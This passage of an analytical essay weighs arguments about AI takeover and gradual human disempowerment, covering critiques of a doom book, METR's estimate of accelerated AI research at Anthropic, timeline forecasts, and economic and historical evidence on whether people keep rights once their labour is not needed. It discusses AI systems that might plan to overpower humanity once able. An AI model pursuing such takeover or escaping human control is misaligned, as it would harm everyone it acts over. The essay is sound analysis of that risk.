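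This is a serious problem for anyone who says that current methods are certain to fail. The more Sable resembles earlier AI, the more people could have learned from studying those systems, while a large difference between them would require a sudden jump. Harms partly answers this by arguing that an AI too weak to take over the world has little reason to think about doing so, and that the first AI with a real chance might also be the first to plan for it. A smooth increase in ability could then produce an abrupt change in behaviour. Harms admits that it might not, and nobody can settle this by studying models that are still too weak to take over.

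Collier also doubts that there is a particular level of intelligence at which an AI becomes able to take over the world. There may be a wide range of levels at which AI outperforms human experts but could not defeat humanity alone, and the outcome would then depend on what people and other AI systems did. Collier accepts that the chance of everyone dying is unacceptably high and objects mainly to the book's certainty. The objection to that certainty succeeds, because the reply gives good reasons to fear failure but does not show that failure is inevitable.

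### Whether one system would pull ahead

*The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in the newsletter Understanding AI, questions whether one AI would gain a decisive lead. It points out that someone losing to a chess computer can run a copy of the same program and follow its advice. The reviewer expects the first superhuman AI to be only slightly more intelligent than the cleverest people, and rival companies to match it within months. A rogue AI would then have to outwit "humans advised by the second-best AI". It would also start with far fewer resources than governments have. The physicists who built the atomic bomb were cleverer than Franklin Roosevelt, but Roosevelt stayed in charge because building it took the resources of a government.

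How much this helps depends partly on speed. If the pace of progress doubles, a company six months ahead of its rivals has a lead worth a year of progress at the old rate. The second-best AI that most people can use may also be well behind the best. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who notes that AI companies have unreleased models more powerful than anything the public can use, and run them with vastly more computing power.

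Even if no AI quickly pulls far ahead, the second-best AI can protect people from the best one only if it is on our side, and companies that train their systems in similar ways may give them similar faults. The review in Understanding AI predicts that people will still be able to copy leading models and give the copies different goals, which assumes some success at alignment. Competition between systems does not automatically protect people either. In Critch's story about the production web, humanity dies out even though no company or AI system dominates. The criticism therefore weakens accounts in which one AI quickly overpowers everyone, but it does not show how people would fare in a world of many powerful AIs.

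### New evidence that AI research is accelerating

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests advanced AI models, published the most detailed outside study so far of AI's effect on AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, and were confident that faster growth in training computing power had not caused the acceleration.

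Estimates of the new rate of progress ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old rate, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmark scores, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. The earlier introduction of reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, may also explain part of the increase. Epoch AI, a research group, found that progress sped up around the time companies introduced these models. That speed-up may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

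Readers cannot fully check the main conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its staff had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis would be especially useful for judging whether the feedback loop will continue. Salvaggio notes that the assessment came shortly before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. METR took no payment for the work but received free use of Anthropic's models.

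Other measures also suggest a large effect. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, used standard economic models to calculate that coding agents alone had more than doubled each researcher's output, if the code was as good and as concise as before. By this calculation, eight times as much code did not mean eight times as much research.

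Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI is plausibly the cause. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in a private version of that statement, the company called it plausible that it had already passed that mark. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and in an amended filing on 10 November that it had met it. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

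On the same day, the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. Three months earlier, the most bullish of them had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Their methods produced different dates:

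| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only runs that match METR's estimate for November | February 2027 |
| Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth of automation at Anthropic | Late 2027 |
| Extending the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The dates are less independent than they look, because the methods rely heavily on data from one company. Even the forecasters' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would speed up progress by November as much as they now think it has. That miss shows that AI can improve faster than enthusiasts expect, but also that these models can be far wrong, so their forecasts call for some caution.

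Davidson argues that the METR findings are strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all of AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating until it reaches superintelligence. AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress without a chip shortage stopping it, which counts against the strictest theories about bottlenecks. A shortage could still slow progress later, and Davidson calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". Even without one, Davidson expects full automation of AI research to make progress two to three times faster, and doubts that society could handle that.

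None of these estimates measures the goals of AI systems or whether one could defeat humanity. A company could go through an intelligence explosion and still end up with AI that does exactly what the company asks. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

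### What the speed of progress changes

Slower progress would make mistakes easier to correct, but it would not by itself give AI the right goals. Developers would still have to work out why a model misbehaves and find a remedy that also works on stronger models. Harms thinks AI developers already see a steady trickle of warning signs, but none blatant enough to make most developers change course.

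The new evidence of fast progress makes the case for waiting weaker than it was when Collier's review appeared, but it does not refute the bargaining-power argument. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which bears more directly on that argument than on the takeover argument. Even if AI gains that ability, Narayanan and Kapoor's speed limits would still apply to its adoption. But if those limits turn out to be weaker than in the past, people will have less time to protect their position before they lose the leverage to do so.

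"Gradual" disempowerment may not be very gradual. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* that the word only distinguishes the process from a sudden takeover. The writer Benjamin Todd suggested it could take five to ten years, and Mowshowitz thinks people could pass the point of no return even sooner. He also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who in early 2025 expected an irrecoverable loss of control within one to five years but human extinction only after ten to twenty, because robots are hard to build. On that timeline, people could live for a decade or more after losing any realistic chance to change course.

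## How replacing human labour could remove people's bargaining power

The bargaining-power argument starts from an explanation of why modern institutions treat people as well as they do. Companies, governments and armies need people to work, think and follow orders, so they have to offer people something in return. Kulveit and colleagues build the argument from six claims:

1. Large systems such as the economy and the state mostly give people what they want, although nothing guarantees this.
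2. People influence these systems explicitly, for example by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
3. As the systems come to need less human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward behaviour that harms people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
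6. If several systems drift away from human interests together, people will probably become disempowered, perhaps so completely that they cannot meet their basic needs.

In the first claim, Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions that depend on people eventually collapse if they treat people badly enough. This does not mean that today's institutions are fair, and the paper mentions human trafficking as a trade that survives because some people pay for it.

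People use explicit influence on purpose when they vote, go on strike or boycott a company. Their implicit influence is harder to notice because it comes from everyday work and cooperation. A state can collect taxes cheaply because most people pay voluntarily, and a law has little effect unless officials, judges and police officers apply it. Someone can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted wages, and the buyer has money because another employer needed work done. Kulveit and colleagues think implicit influence matters more, but nobody has observed a society without it.

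In the United States, about 60% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces, goes to paying people for work, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. The economy therefore consists largely of people producing things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues call the 60% figure remarkably stable over more than a century, but *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) cites official statistics in which the labour share fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. Kulveit and colleagues think AI could cause a much larger fall, to zero.

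### A bargaining example

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company produces 100 with its workers and 20 without them, and the workers could earn 10 elsewhere. Without an agreement, the two sides would have 30 in total, so an agreement adds 70. If they split this gain equally, each side gets 35 more, which leaves the workers with 45 and the company with 55.

Now suppose AI raises output to 105 with the workers and 95 without them. Without an agreement, the company would have 95 and the workers 10, which also adds up to 105, so there is no gain to split. If they do agree, the workers get 10 and the company keeps 95. The workers still add 10 to output, but the company loses nothing if they leave, because it saves the 10 it pays them.

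With an equal split, the general rule is:

workers' pay = ½ × (output with workers − output without workers + pay elsewhere)

| Situation | Output with workers | Output without workers | Pay elsewhere | Gain from agreement | Workers' pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | 20 | 10 | 70 | 45 |
| AI replaces most of what workers do | 105 | 95 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Other employers adopt the same AI | 105 | 95 | 2 | 8 | 6 |
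| AI still needs workers for essential tasks | 300 | 95 | 10 | 195 | 107.5 |

In the third row, workers do even worse because other employers also have less use for them. In the last row, AI makes them much better off. New technology raises workers' pay if it increases output more with them than without them, and lowers it if the reverse is true.

### Work, taxes, force and spending

Citizens rarely bargain directly with their government, but it has more reason to listen to them if it stands to lose something when they stop cooperating.

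Work gives people leverage, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose it once employers have AI alternatives. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* argues that people could lose this leverage even if nearly everyone still had a job. Pleasant, well-paid jobs might appear in care, teaching, crafts and entertainment, where customers want a human being, but a strike by podcasters or fitness instructors would not stop food from reaching the shops. Services make up about 80% of the French economy, yet strikes in the other 20% can still paralyse the country. On this view, office workers benefit from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers, and would lose that benefit when machines took over the driving and loading. The essay concedes that this explanation is hard to test, since democracy could look healthy until the last vital jobs disappeared.

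The power to stop an economy might also pass from workers to AI companies. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, suggests that these companies could launch the equivalent of a national strike by cutting off a country's access to their systems.

A government that depends on taxing people's work earns more when they are productive, so it has a reason to pay for schools, roads and reliable courts. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue that AI would remove that reason. Their title refers to the resource curse, the tendency of many countries that live off oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average revenue of states in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. If AI companies earned most of the income, that share would rise, and governments would depend more on those companies and less on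 skilled citizens.

People often reply that parents will always want human teachers. Drago and Laine answer that somebody still has to pay for the school, and the state would no longer get its money back through a more productive workforce. But that return is only one of the state's motives for funding schools, and parents with votes could still demand that it fund them.

Governments also need people who are willing to use force. Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways this protects everyone else. Soldiers and police officers may overthrow a government that harms them or the communities they come from, or stand aside while others overthrow it. Individual officers can also refuse an order. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both protections.

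Rulers have historically needed large numbers of people to fight foreign enemies too. *Tearing at the Seams?* (von Knebel, 2026) reviews research suggesting that leaders could more easily raise large armies when they also extended political rights to the people who would serve. Wars were also expensive, and citizens demanded the vote in return for higher taxes. A state with autonomous weapons would need fewer recruits, and taxes on AI companies could pay for its wars.

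Spending gives people leverage because companies want their money. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, people and the market currently serve each other because people are both its producers and its consumers. But most people get their money from work, so if AI took their jobs, they would lose this leverage unless shares or government payments replaced their wages.

Production could keep growing even if ordinary people had little to spend. Drago and Laine expect companies, states and very rich people to buy energy, land, computing power and robots from one another. A government might want more territory, for example, and a billionaire might want to colonise Mars. Companies that sell to ordinary people would lose out, but those that sell to other companies or to the state might not.

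### Why institutions would replace people anyway

Kulveit and colleagues think each institution would have its own reasons to take steps towards making people powerless, even though hardly anyone would choose that outcome. Companies would face the pressure from more automated rivals that Critch described, and AI would also lower their costs. Human experts take years to train, whereas a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers have to pay social security contributions and meet safety standards for their staff, but face few similar costs for AI. Expecting automation can also speed it up, because people stop training for jobs they think will disappear, and employers stop paying for the training.

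Governments would face similar pressure from rival countries. Automated officials could also work all night, apply rules consistently and refuse bribes. They would be unlikely to build a following of their own, which would appeal to rulers who want more control. Some of these are good reasons to automate, so opposing AI in government altogether would mean giving up real benefits.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, thanks to owning shares, government payments or a universal basic income, but they direct a shrinking part of the economy. Growth would be high, crime might fall and public services might improve, so people could easily miss their loss of influence. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in a rich economy because AI-run businesses outbid them for land,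 energy and raw materials. Virtual entertainment might stay cheap while food and housing became unaffordable. People could also come to depend, like cattle on an industrial farm, on systems they can neither understand nor influence.

People could lose relative power without losing it in absolute terms, because a tiny share of an enormous economy could still make someone rich. That person would go hungry only if the price of necessities rose faster than their income, or if somebody took the income away. The argument is therefore incomplete without an explanation of why people with little influence could not keep even a small share.

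### When a threat of revolt forces elites to share power

People who cannot strike may still be able to revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson (2001), in *A Theory of Political Transitions*, developed an influential model of when this threat makes a rich elite give everyone the vote. Acemoglu (2026), in *Institutional Change, Democratization and Persistence*, a set of lectures at MIT, presents a later version. In it, poor citizens prefer a revolt to living under the elite with no redistribution if:

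θ > μ

Here θ is the share of income that goes to the rich, and μ is the share of the economy's productive capacity that a revolt would destroy. Without a revolt, the poor receive 1 − θ of output. After a successful one, they share the remaining 1 − μ. If the rich receive 60% of income and a revolt would destroy 30% of output, a successful revolt raises the poor's share from 40% to 70% of the original output. The 2001 article instead uses θ for the poor's share and μ for the share of income that survives a revolt.

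Even when a revolt would pay, the elite gives up power only if three more conditions hold:

- Promises of redistribution are not enough to prevent the revolt.
- Democracy would prevent it.
- Repression is too expensive, or κ ≥ κ̄. Here κ is the share of income that repression would cost, and κ̄ is the level at which the elite would rather accept democracy than pay it.

An elite's promises to redistribute money often fail because people can organise a revolt only at certain times. Once the threat has passed, the elite can stop sharing its money. The right to vote makes such promises more believable because people can still vote for redistribution when they can no longer threaten revolt.

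Cheap automated policing lowers the cost of repression, κ. If κ falls below the threshold κ̄, the elite uses repression instead of sharing power. AI could also make repression more likely by raising κ̄. Greater inequality would make democracy more costly for the rich, because voters would want to tax them more. Better surveillance could make it harder for people to organise, so the elite would face serious threats less often and could afford to spend more on repressing each one.

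The condition does not include the ability to strike, so people without jobs could still force concessions in this model as long as repression stayed expensive. Automation might even make revolt more tempting, because less output would be lost if people could seize machines that kept working without skilled staff. The bargaining-power argument therefore explains why elites would stop sharing power only if AI replaces soldiers and police officers as well as other workers.

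The model may exaggerate the importance of revolt. Von Knebel considers it unlikely that elites' fear of losing power was the main cause of modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are not especially likely to be democratic. But the other explanations in the same review include rulers' need for soldiers, war taxes and educated workers. In each of these, rulers still share power because they need people, so this criticism weakens the model more than it weakens the bargaining-power argument.

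Keeping the vote might not be enough to protect people. Another model in Acemoglu's lectures has a small landowning elite that can spend money on political influence. Democracy gives citizens an advantage, but the elite spends just enough extra to cancel it out. Economic rules that favour ordinary people are then only as likely as under a dictatorship. Citizens do better if democracy also makes the elite's spending less effective, as limits on political donations might.

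In *Is democracy a fad?*, Garfinkel (2021) applied Acemoglu and Robinson's ideas to automation. Dictatorship was the normal form of government for most of the past five thousand years. Industrialisation gave elites less to fear from democracy, because voters cannot divide a factory as easily as a large estate, and factory owners benefit from public schools. It also made refusing democracy riskier for them, because workers lived close together in cities and armies needed mass recruitment.

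Garfinkel argues that automation could reverse both changes. Elites would no longer need to fear strikes or resistance to conscription, and they would not get richer by educating ordinary people. Elites would also have more to lose from elections, since a large population living on welfare payments might vote for radical redistribution. Garfinkel thinks democracy will probably decline over the next several centuries. Part of the case is that democracy used to be rare. That is weak evidence about societies as different as ours, but the argument about incentives would still apply if democracy had been common.

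Drago and Laine also doubt that revolts would restrain rulers, because AI could detect most threats early and cheap drones could defeat an armed uprising. They think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the resource curse, because oil runs out and oil states still need human officials and soldiers, while AI keeps improving and could replace those people too. They conclude that a country would probably need to be a democracy already to escape the curse.

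### Does one person have any bargaining power today?

The economist Tyler Cowen found these arguments unconvincing. In *Gradual Empowerment?*, a February 2025 response to Kulveit and colleagues on Marginal Revolution, he argues that an individual already has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies hardly ever unite against anyone except extreme criminals because their members do not collude enough. He expects AI systems to be just as divided, since those in China and America are unlikely to conspire with one another. People were also copying the Chinese model DeepSeek very cheaply, so he expects many people to own AI and keep one another in check.

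Cowen is right about individuals, but people get their leverage by acting together. Suppose the company in the first illustration has ten workers, each of whom could earn 1 elsewhere. If one leaves, the others cover most of the work and output falls only from 100 to 98. A worker bargaining alone would get 1.5. If all ten bargained this way, they would get 15 in total, but they could get 45 by threatening to leave together. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* similarly says that a group has power if it can coordinate and can either fight or stop doing work that others need.

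People could also lose that leverage without any collusion between AI systems or their owners. Companies that compete fiercely might each decide to replace their staff. Today, someone with a bad employer can look for another one who needs their work, but they would lose that option if no employer needed it.

Cowen's point about ownership is harder to answer. If ordinary people owned useful AI, they would have an income and something to trade, and rival companies or politicians would have reasons to seek their support. Competition could then protect people in much the way Cowen expects, depending on how much AI they own and whether they can keep it.

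### Wages can rise while labour's share falls

Economists have another reason to doubt the argument, which is that people can earn more even when a smaller share of income goes to labour. Autor and Kausik start from a simple identity:

average wage = labour share × output per unit of labour

If an hour of work produces $100 and workers get 60% of that, the hourly wage is $60. If automation raises output to $150 an hour but cuts workers' share to 50%, the wage rises to $75.

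Autor and Kausik used data from the United States and eleven other industrialised countries to estimate which effect is larger. They found that further automation that lowers the labour share should raise average wages in all twelve. For the United States, where they had the most data, a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise average wages by about 2.4%. They estimate that the falling labour share accounted for about 16% of American real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Productivity improvements and more capital per worker explained most of the rest.

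These results assume a competitive economy. If the labour share falls because large companies gain the power to raise prices or hold down pay, Autor and Kausik expect wages to fall too. Average wages can also rise while many people lose out. And in their model, a falling labour share raises wages only until the share reaches some level above zero. Further falls then lower wages, which reach zero if the share does.

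AI Frontiers' guest essay *How AI Could Benefit Workers, Even If It Displaces Most Jobs* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that the labour share could even rise. It cites farming, which employed 80–90% of American workers in the 18th century and now employs fewer than 2%, while real income per worker has grown about 25-fold. Machines made farm products so cheap that people now spend most of their money on other things. A pound of corn costs about 10 cents at the farm, but a pound of corn chips costs about $4, partly because people still drive the lorries and stock the shelves. When machines do some tasks extremely well, the remaining human tasks become bottlenecks and take a larger share of spending. Workers may therefore be better off with AI that far outperforms them at some tasks than with AI that is only slightly better, which could replace them without making anything much cheaper.

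This optimism depends on the bottlenecks lasting. The essay accepts that if AI could do every task, the owners of the machines would receive almost all the income, although ordinary living standards might still rise because goods would be so cheap. It predicts that people left with nothing would demand political change, and notes that riots by English farm workers increased the pressure for the voting reform of 1832. But this assumes that the authorities cannot easily suppress unrest, and AI might make suppression easier.

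Kulveit and colleagues also expect that wages could rise at first. In a simplified model in their paper, wages grow as AI automates more tasks, then collapse shortly before it can do all of them. So the economists' findings and the bargaining-power argument can both be right, at different stages. Rising wages would show that employers still needed people, but would be weak evidence that this would last. They would also be weak evidence of political leverage, since people can be well paid for jobs, such as personal chef, in which a strike would not bring the country to a halt.

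### What the argument assumes

The most important assumption is that AI will eventually do nearly everything a society cannot manage without. The argument does not require AI to eliminate every job, as the example of the podcasters shows, but a small group of indispensable workers could keep considerable leverage. The AI Frontiers essay considers full automation a long way off, because it would require machines that excel at both physical and mental work, and customers who want robots to serve them in almost every part of life. If AI took over all office work but no physical work, dockers, electricians and nurses would still have the power to strike.

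The argument also assumes that ordinary people will own little of the new wealth. Carvalho expects ownership to become very concentrated if advanced AI continues to require huge investments and secret knowledge, because a few companies could serve the whole world online. If advanced AI became cheap to build, it could have more owners. Autor and Kausik warn that a fall in labour's share of income could endanger democracy if workers own little capital, even while their wages rise.

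Wide ownership might not last, either. In the interview with Wiblin, David Duvenaud said the English aristocracy had land and political connections before the Industrial Revolution but mostly missed out on the wealth it created. The comparison fits people who own houses or shares in older companies better than people who own part of the AI industry. Even the AI owners would need courts and governments to keep enforcing their property rights after the owners had lost the power to insist on it.

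Finally, the argument assumes that people's rights depend heavily on their leverage. Carvalho thinks elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education, and none to support a basic income, but presents this as an unlikely extreme. People might keep their rights because of laws, moral beliefs or habit. *When The Future Doesn’t Need Us* treats the stability of existing institutions as the most likely reason the argument could fail, and gives the example of retired people, who have great political influence although they do not work. But retired people live among workers whose labour the economy still needs and who hope to retire too, so we can infer little from their example about what would happen if almost nobody's work were needed.

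## Do rights survive when workers are not needed? Evidence from history

The bargaining-power argument assumes that people keep their rights mainly because someone needs their work, taxes or military service. Every country has always needed at least one of these. But history provides a partial test, because some governments have depended on their people much less than others, and workers have sometimes suddenly become more valuable.

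The policy writer Anton Leicht, in *AI & Jobs*, describes three positions on what full automation would do to people's rights and welfare. According to the "thin veneer" view, democracy, welfare and charity depend on people's leverage and would disappear once people could no longer strike or revolt. According to the "deep utopia" view, people want to look after one another and would do so generously if there were enough for everyone. Leicht prefers a "thick veneer" view, in which laws and habits would protect people for some time but eventually decay, and people would then have no leverage to restore them.

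The first view predicts that rights will be weaker wherever rulers need people less. The second predicts that support will grow with wealth, regardless of who does the work. The third is the hardest to test because it predicts a delay.

### Rights as a thin cover over leverage

Oil-rich states provide the closest thing to a test. A rentier state gets most of its money from natural resources rather than from taxes on its people's work, and the oil industry employs few people for the income it brings in. If rights depend on bargaining power, rulers of oil states should share less power than rulers who depend on taxpayers.

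In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data from 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 to test whether a country's fuel exports, as a share of GDP, predicted its score on a 0-to-10 democracy scale five years later. He controlled for average income, the Muslim share of the population, OECD membership and how democratic the country had been at the start. Relying on oil as heavily as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait did in 1995 lowered a country's score by about 1.5 points, and an equal reliance on other minerals lowered it by 2.1. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ far more people, did not lower it. The thin-veneer view predicts this difference, but the reason could also be that money from farm exports mostly goes to private owners rather than the state.

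Ross suggested several ways oil could hold back democracy. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say in government. They can also pay for more police and soldiers. And growth based on oil may not bring the social changes that usually help democracy.

Ross's study mostly compares countries with one another, and countries such as Saudi Arabia and Sweden differ in many ways besides oil. When he compared each country only with its own past, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant, as he noted in a footnote.

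Haber and Menaldo centred their criticism on this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They followed individual countries over time, using data going back to 1800, and found no evidence that oil made them less democratic. They concluded that at least 45 of the 53 countries that relied on natural resources had either benefited or seen no effect.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and found each side partly right. There was no strong evidence that oil harmed democracy before the 1970s, but plenty from about 1980. For most of the two centuries hardly any country produced much oil. In 1949 only four produced at least $100 worth per person, compared with 49 in 2006. Foreign companies also kept most of the profits until the 1970s, when governments nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms. After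 1980, other countries became democratic at more than twice the rate of the oil producers. If only countries with at least $500 of oil per person count as producers, the difference is fivefold.

So oil became a political problem when rulers gained control of the income. A government that collected large taxes from AI companies would be in a similar position. If a government could not tax them, it would not resemble a modern oil state, and its citizens might have more to fear from the companies.

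Later research mostly supports Ross, at least on dictatorships. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found that oil was associated with less democracy, although the link varied considerably between regions and kinds of institutions. Ross (2015), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, notes that no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy since 1960. He also cites an experiment with 1,863 villagers in Indonesia, in which a "taxation" treatment led people to watch officials more closely than a "windfall" treatment, which had no such effect. The experiment is some of the best evidence that taxes themselves make people demand more of their government, because it does not depend on comparing very different countries.

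Results for countries that were already democratic are mixed. Some studies in Ross's 2015 review find that oil made democracies more stable, some find no such effect, and others find that it stabilised rich democracies with strong institutions but undermined poorer ones. *Oil discoveries and democracy* found that countries with major discoveries ended up on average 8% less democratic than they would otherwise have been, but it found no significant change in India and Colombia, which had reached high levels of democracy before their biggest discoveries. Bergougui and Murshed (2020), who studied 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, found apparent evidence of a curse when they did not account for earlier institutions.

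Norway is the best-known example of a country that was already a well-established democracy when it discovered oil, in the late 1960s. Ross saw no discernible harm to democracy there. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll (2026) note that Botswana was also a democracy when it found diamonds and has not become less democratic since.

They also studied Guyana, a more fragile democracy where ExxonMobil found vast oil deposits in 2015. Its government delayed a constitutionally required election, lost it in 2020 and refused to leave office for five months. But most of the people Swenson and Schmoll interviewed traced the problem mainly to distrust between communities and parties and a weak commitment to democratic procedures, rather than to oil. Swenson and Schmoll also blame a winner-takes-all electoral system. Police spending has grown more slowly than the national budget, and the share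 of workers with government jobs rose only from 22% in late 2017 to 23% in early 2021. Oil production started in December 2019, so there has been little time for slower effects to appear.

Norway's institutions coped with a fuel windfall, but this is weaker evidence about automation than it seems, because the government still needed its people. In 1995, fuel exports were worth about 13% of Norway's GDP, compared with 46% of Kuwait's, and Norwegians continued to do most of the country's work and pay taxes on it.

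### How people won rights in the first place

The thin-veneer view is also that people originally got their rights because they could withhold something or make threats. The right to vote is a good test of this because governments extended it at known dates, so researchers can look at what came before. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, governments extend the vote because of the threat of revolt. In *Workers of the World, Unite!* (2014), the economists Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen found support for this in Europe between 1820 and 1938, when governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events in other countries.

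The need for mass armies is another possible explanation for the spread of voting rights. In 1918 Britain gave the vote to nearly all men over 21, many of whom had just fought in the war without having the right to vote. The same law gave the vote to many women over 30, whose war work had become hard to ignore.

Elites may also have extended the vote because they were competing with one another. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argue in *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?* (2004) that much of Britain's elite wanted more voters for its own reasons. When the electorate was small, politicians could win by giving favours to a few groups. With a larger electorate, they had more reason to offer services that benefited nearly everyone, such as sewers and clean water, which the growing cities badly needed.

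These explanations are often hard to tell apart. Britain's Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate. A year earlier, protesters had broken through the railings of Hyde Park in London, which fits the explanation that reform came from fear of revolt. But the Conservative politician Benjamin Disraeli also wanted his party, rather than the Liberals, to get the credit for reform. The view that only threats work fits New Zealand less well. Its parliament gave women the vote in 1893 after a long petition campaign, although women had neither served in the army nor threatened a revolution.

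If competition within an elite is sometimes enough to secure rights, people might keep some influence after their work loses its value, because one faction could still want their votes. This would help only while the factions still settled their disputes by elections.

People do not automatically gain rights when their work becomes more valuable, either. The Black Death killed perhaps a third to a half of Europe's population in the mid-14th century. In England, wages rose despite laws to hold them down, and serfdom gradually disappeared. But further east, landowners in Poland, Prussia and Russia eventually restricted peasants' right to leave and demanded more unpaid work, and Russia's law code of 1649 bound peasants to the land permanently.

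In *The Causes of Slavery or Serfdom* (1970), the economist Evsey Domar argued that scarce labour can itself lead to serfdom. Where land is plentiful and workers are few, peasants can farm for themselves or ask for high wages, so landowners have a strong motive to tie them down if the state will help. Eastern serfdom hardened long after the plague, partly because landowners were selling more grain to the west, so the plague was not its only cause. Still, being needed clearly did not protect these peasants, because their lords could stop them from leaving.

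In a paper on taxing AI, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) describe a milder case in British industry, where real wages stagnated between 1790 and 1830 while output per worker rose quickly. Factories needed workers throughout this period, but Parliament banned unions for much of it. Being needed gives people leverage only if they can refuse to cooperate, and they have more if they can refuse together.

Automation would also change the motives for coercion. A landowner who needs labourers has a reason to pay them, but also a reason to enslave them. In a fully automated economy, there would be little economic reason to force people to work, but also no economic reason to keep anyone fed.

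### Whether abundance and goodwill would be enough

The most confident case for the second position comes from Mechanize, a company that makes training environments for AI and wants to automate all work as soon as possible. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) accept that wages could collapse, possibly below what a person needs to stay alive, but they expect most people to become much richer because they also receive income from investments, property and the state.

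Their main evidence is the growth of the welfare state. In developed countries, public social spending rose from less than 10% of GDP in the early 20th century to between 15% and 35% in the 21st. Much of it supports elderly people, disabled people and parents of young children, for whom work is most burdensome and least useful. Similarly, once machines had made families richer, parents stopped sending their children to work, and governments built schools and widely outlawed child labour.

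Barnett and colleagues also argue that the rich have less political power than people think, because otherwise the rich would have abolished progressive income tax long ago. They calculate that if American GDP and tax revenue both grew tenfold, the government could lower the retirement age to 18 and pay every adult more than $150,000 a year.

Goodwill must explain some of this spending, because someone who can never work has no labor to bargain with. But the welfare state grew when employers and armies needed huge numbers of people, so the thin-veneer view predicts much the same rise. Leicht concedes to the optimists that social spending kept rising after armies became smaller and more dependent on technology, which is hard for that view to explain because the change should have reduced ordinary people's leverage.

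Disabled people, like pensioners, benefit from living among workers. Many of those workers are their relatives, and any worker could become disabled, so a politician who abandons these groups angers many other people too. After full automation, the relatives would have no more leverage over employers than anyone else. They might still have votes, but it is unclear whether those votes would continue to count.

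Support can collapse even while most people work. In an extreme case, Nazi Germany murdered about 70,000 disabled people from hospitals and other institutions in 1940 and 1941, after propaganda had presented them as a burden on everyone else. Hitler stopped the central programme in August 1941 after protests by relatives and church leaders, though doctors kept killing patients less openly. The regime needed public backing for the war, so the relatives had some leverage that the victims lacked.

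Barnett and colleagues compare people after full automation to the citizens of Qatar. Migrants make up about 94% of Qatar's workforce, while citizens can retire at 50 with a pension of at least $5,700 a month. The migrants have far fewer rights than the citizens, which is hard to reconcile with a simple rule that rights go to whoever does the work. But the citizens, though well off, have little say in how the royal family governs. The comparison also assumes that ordinary people would be in the citizens' position. If only the owners of AI were, everyone else would have less bargaining power than the migrants do, because no employer would need their work.

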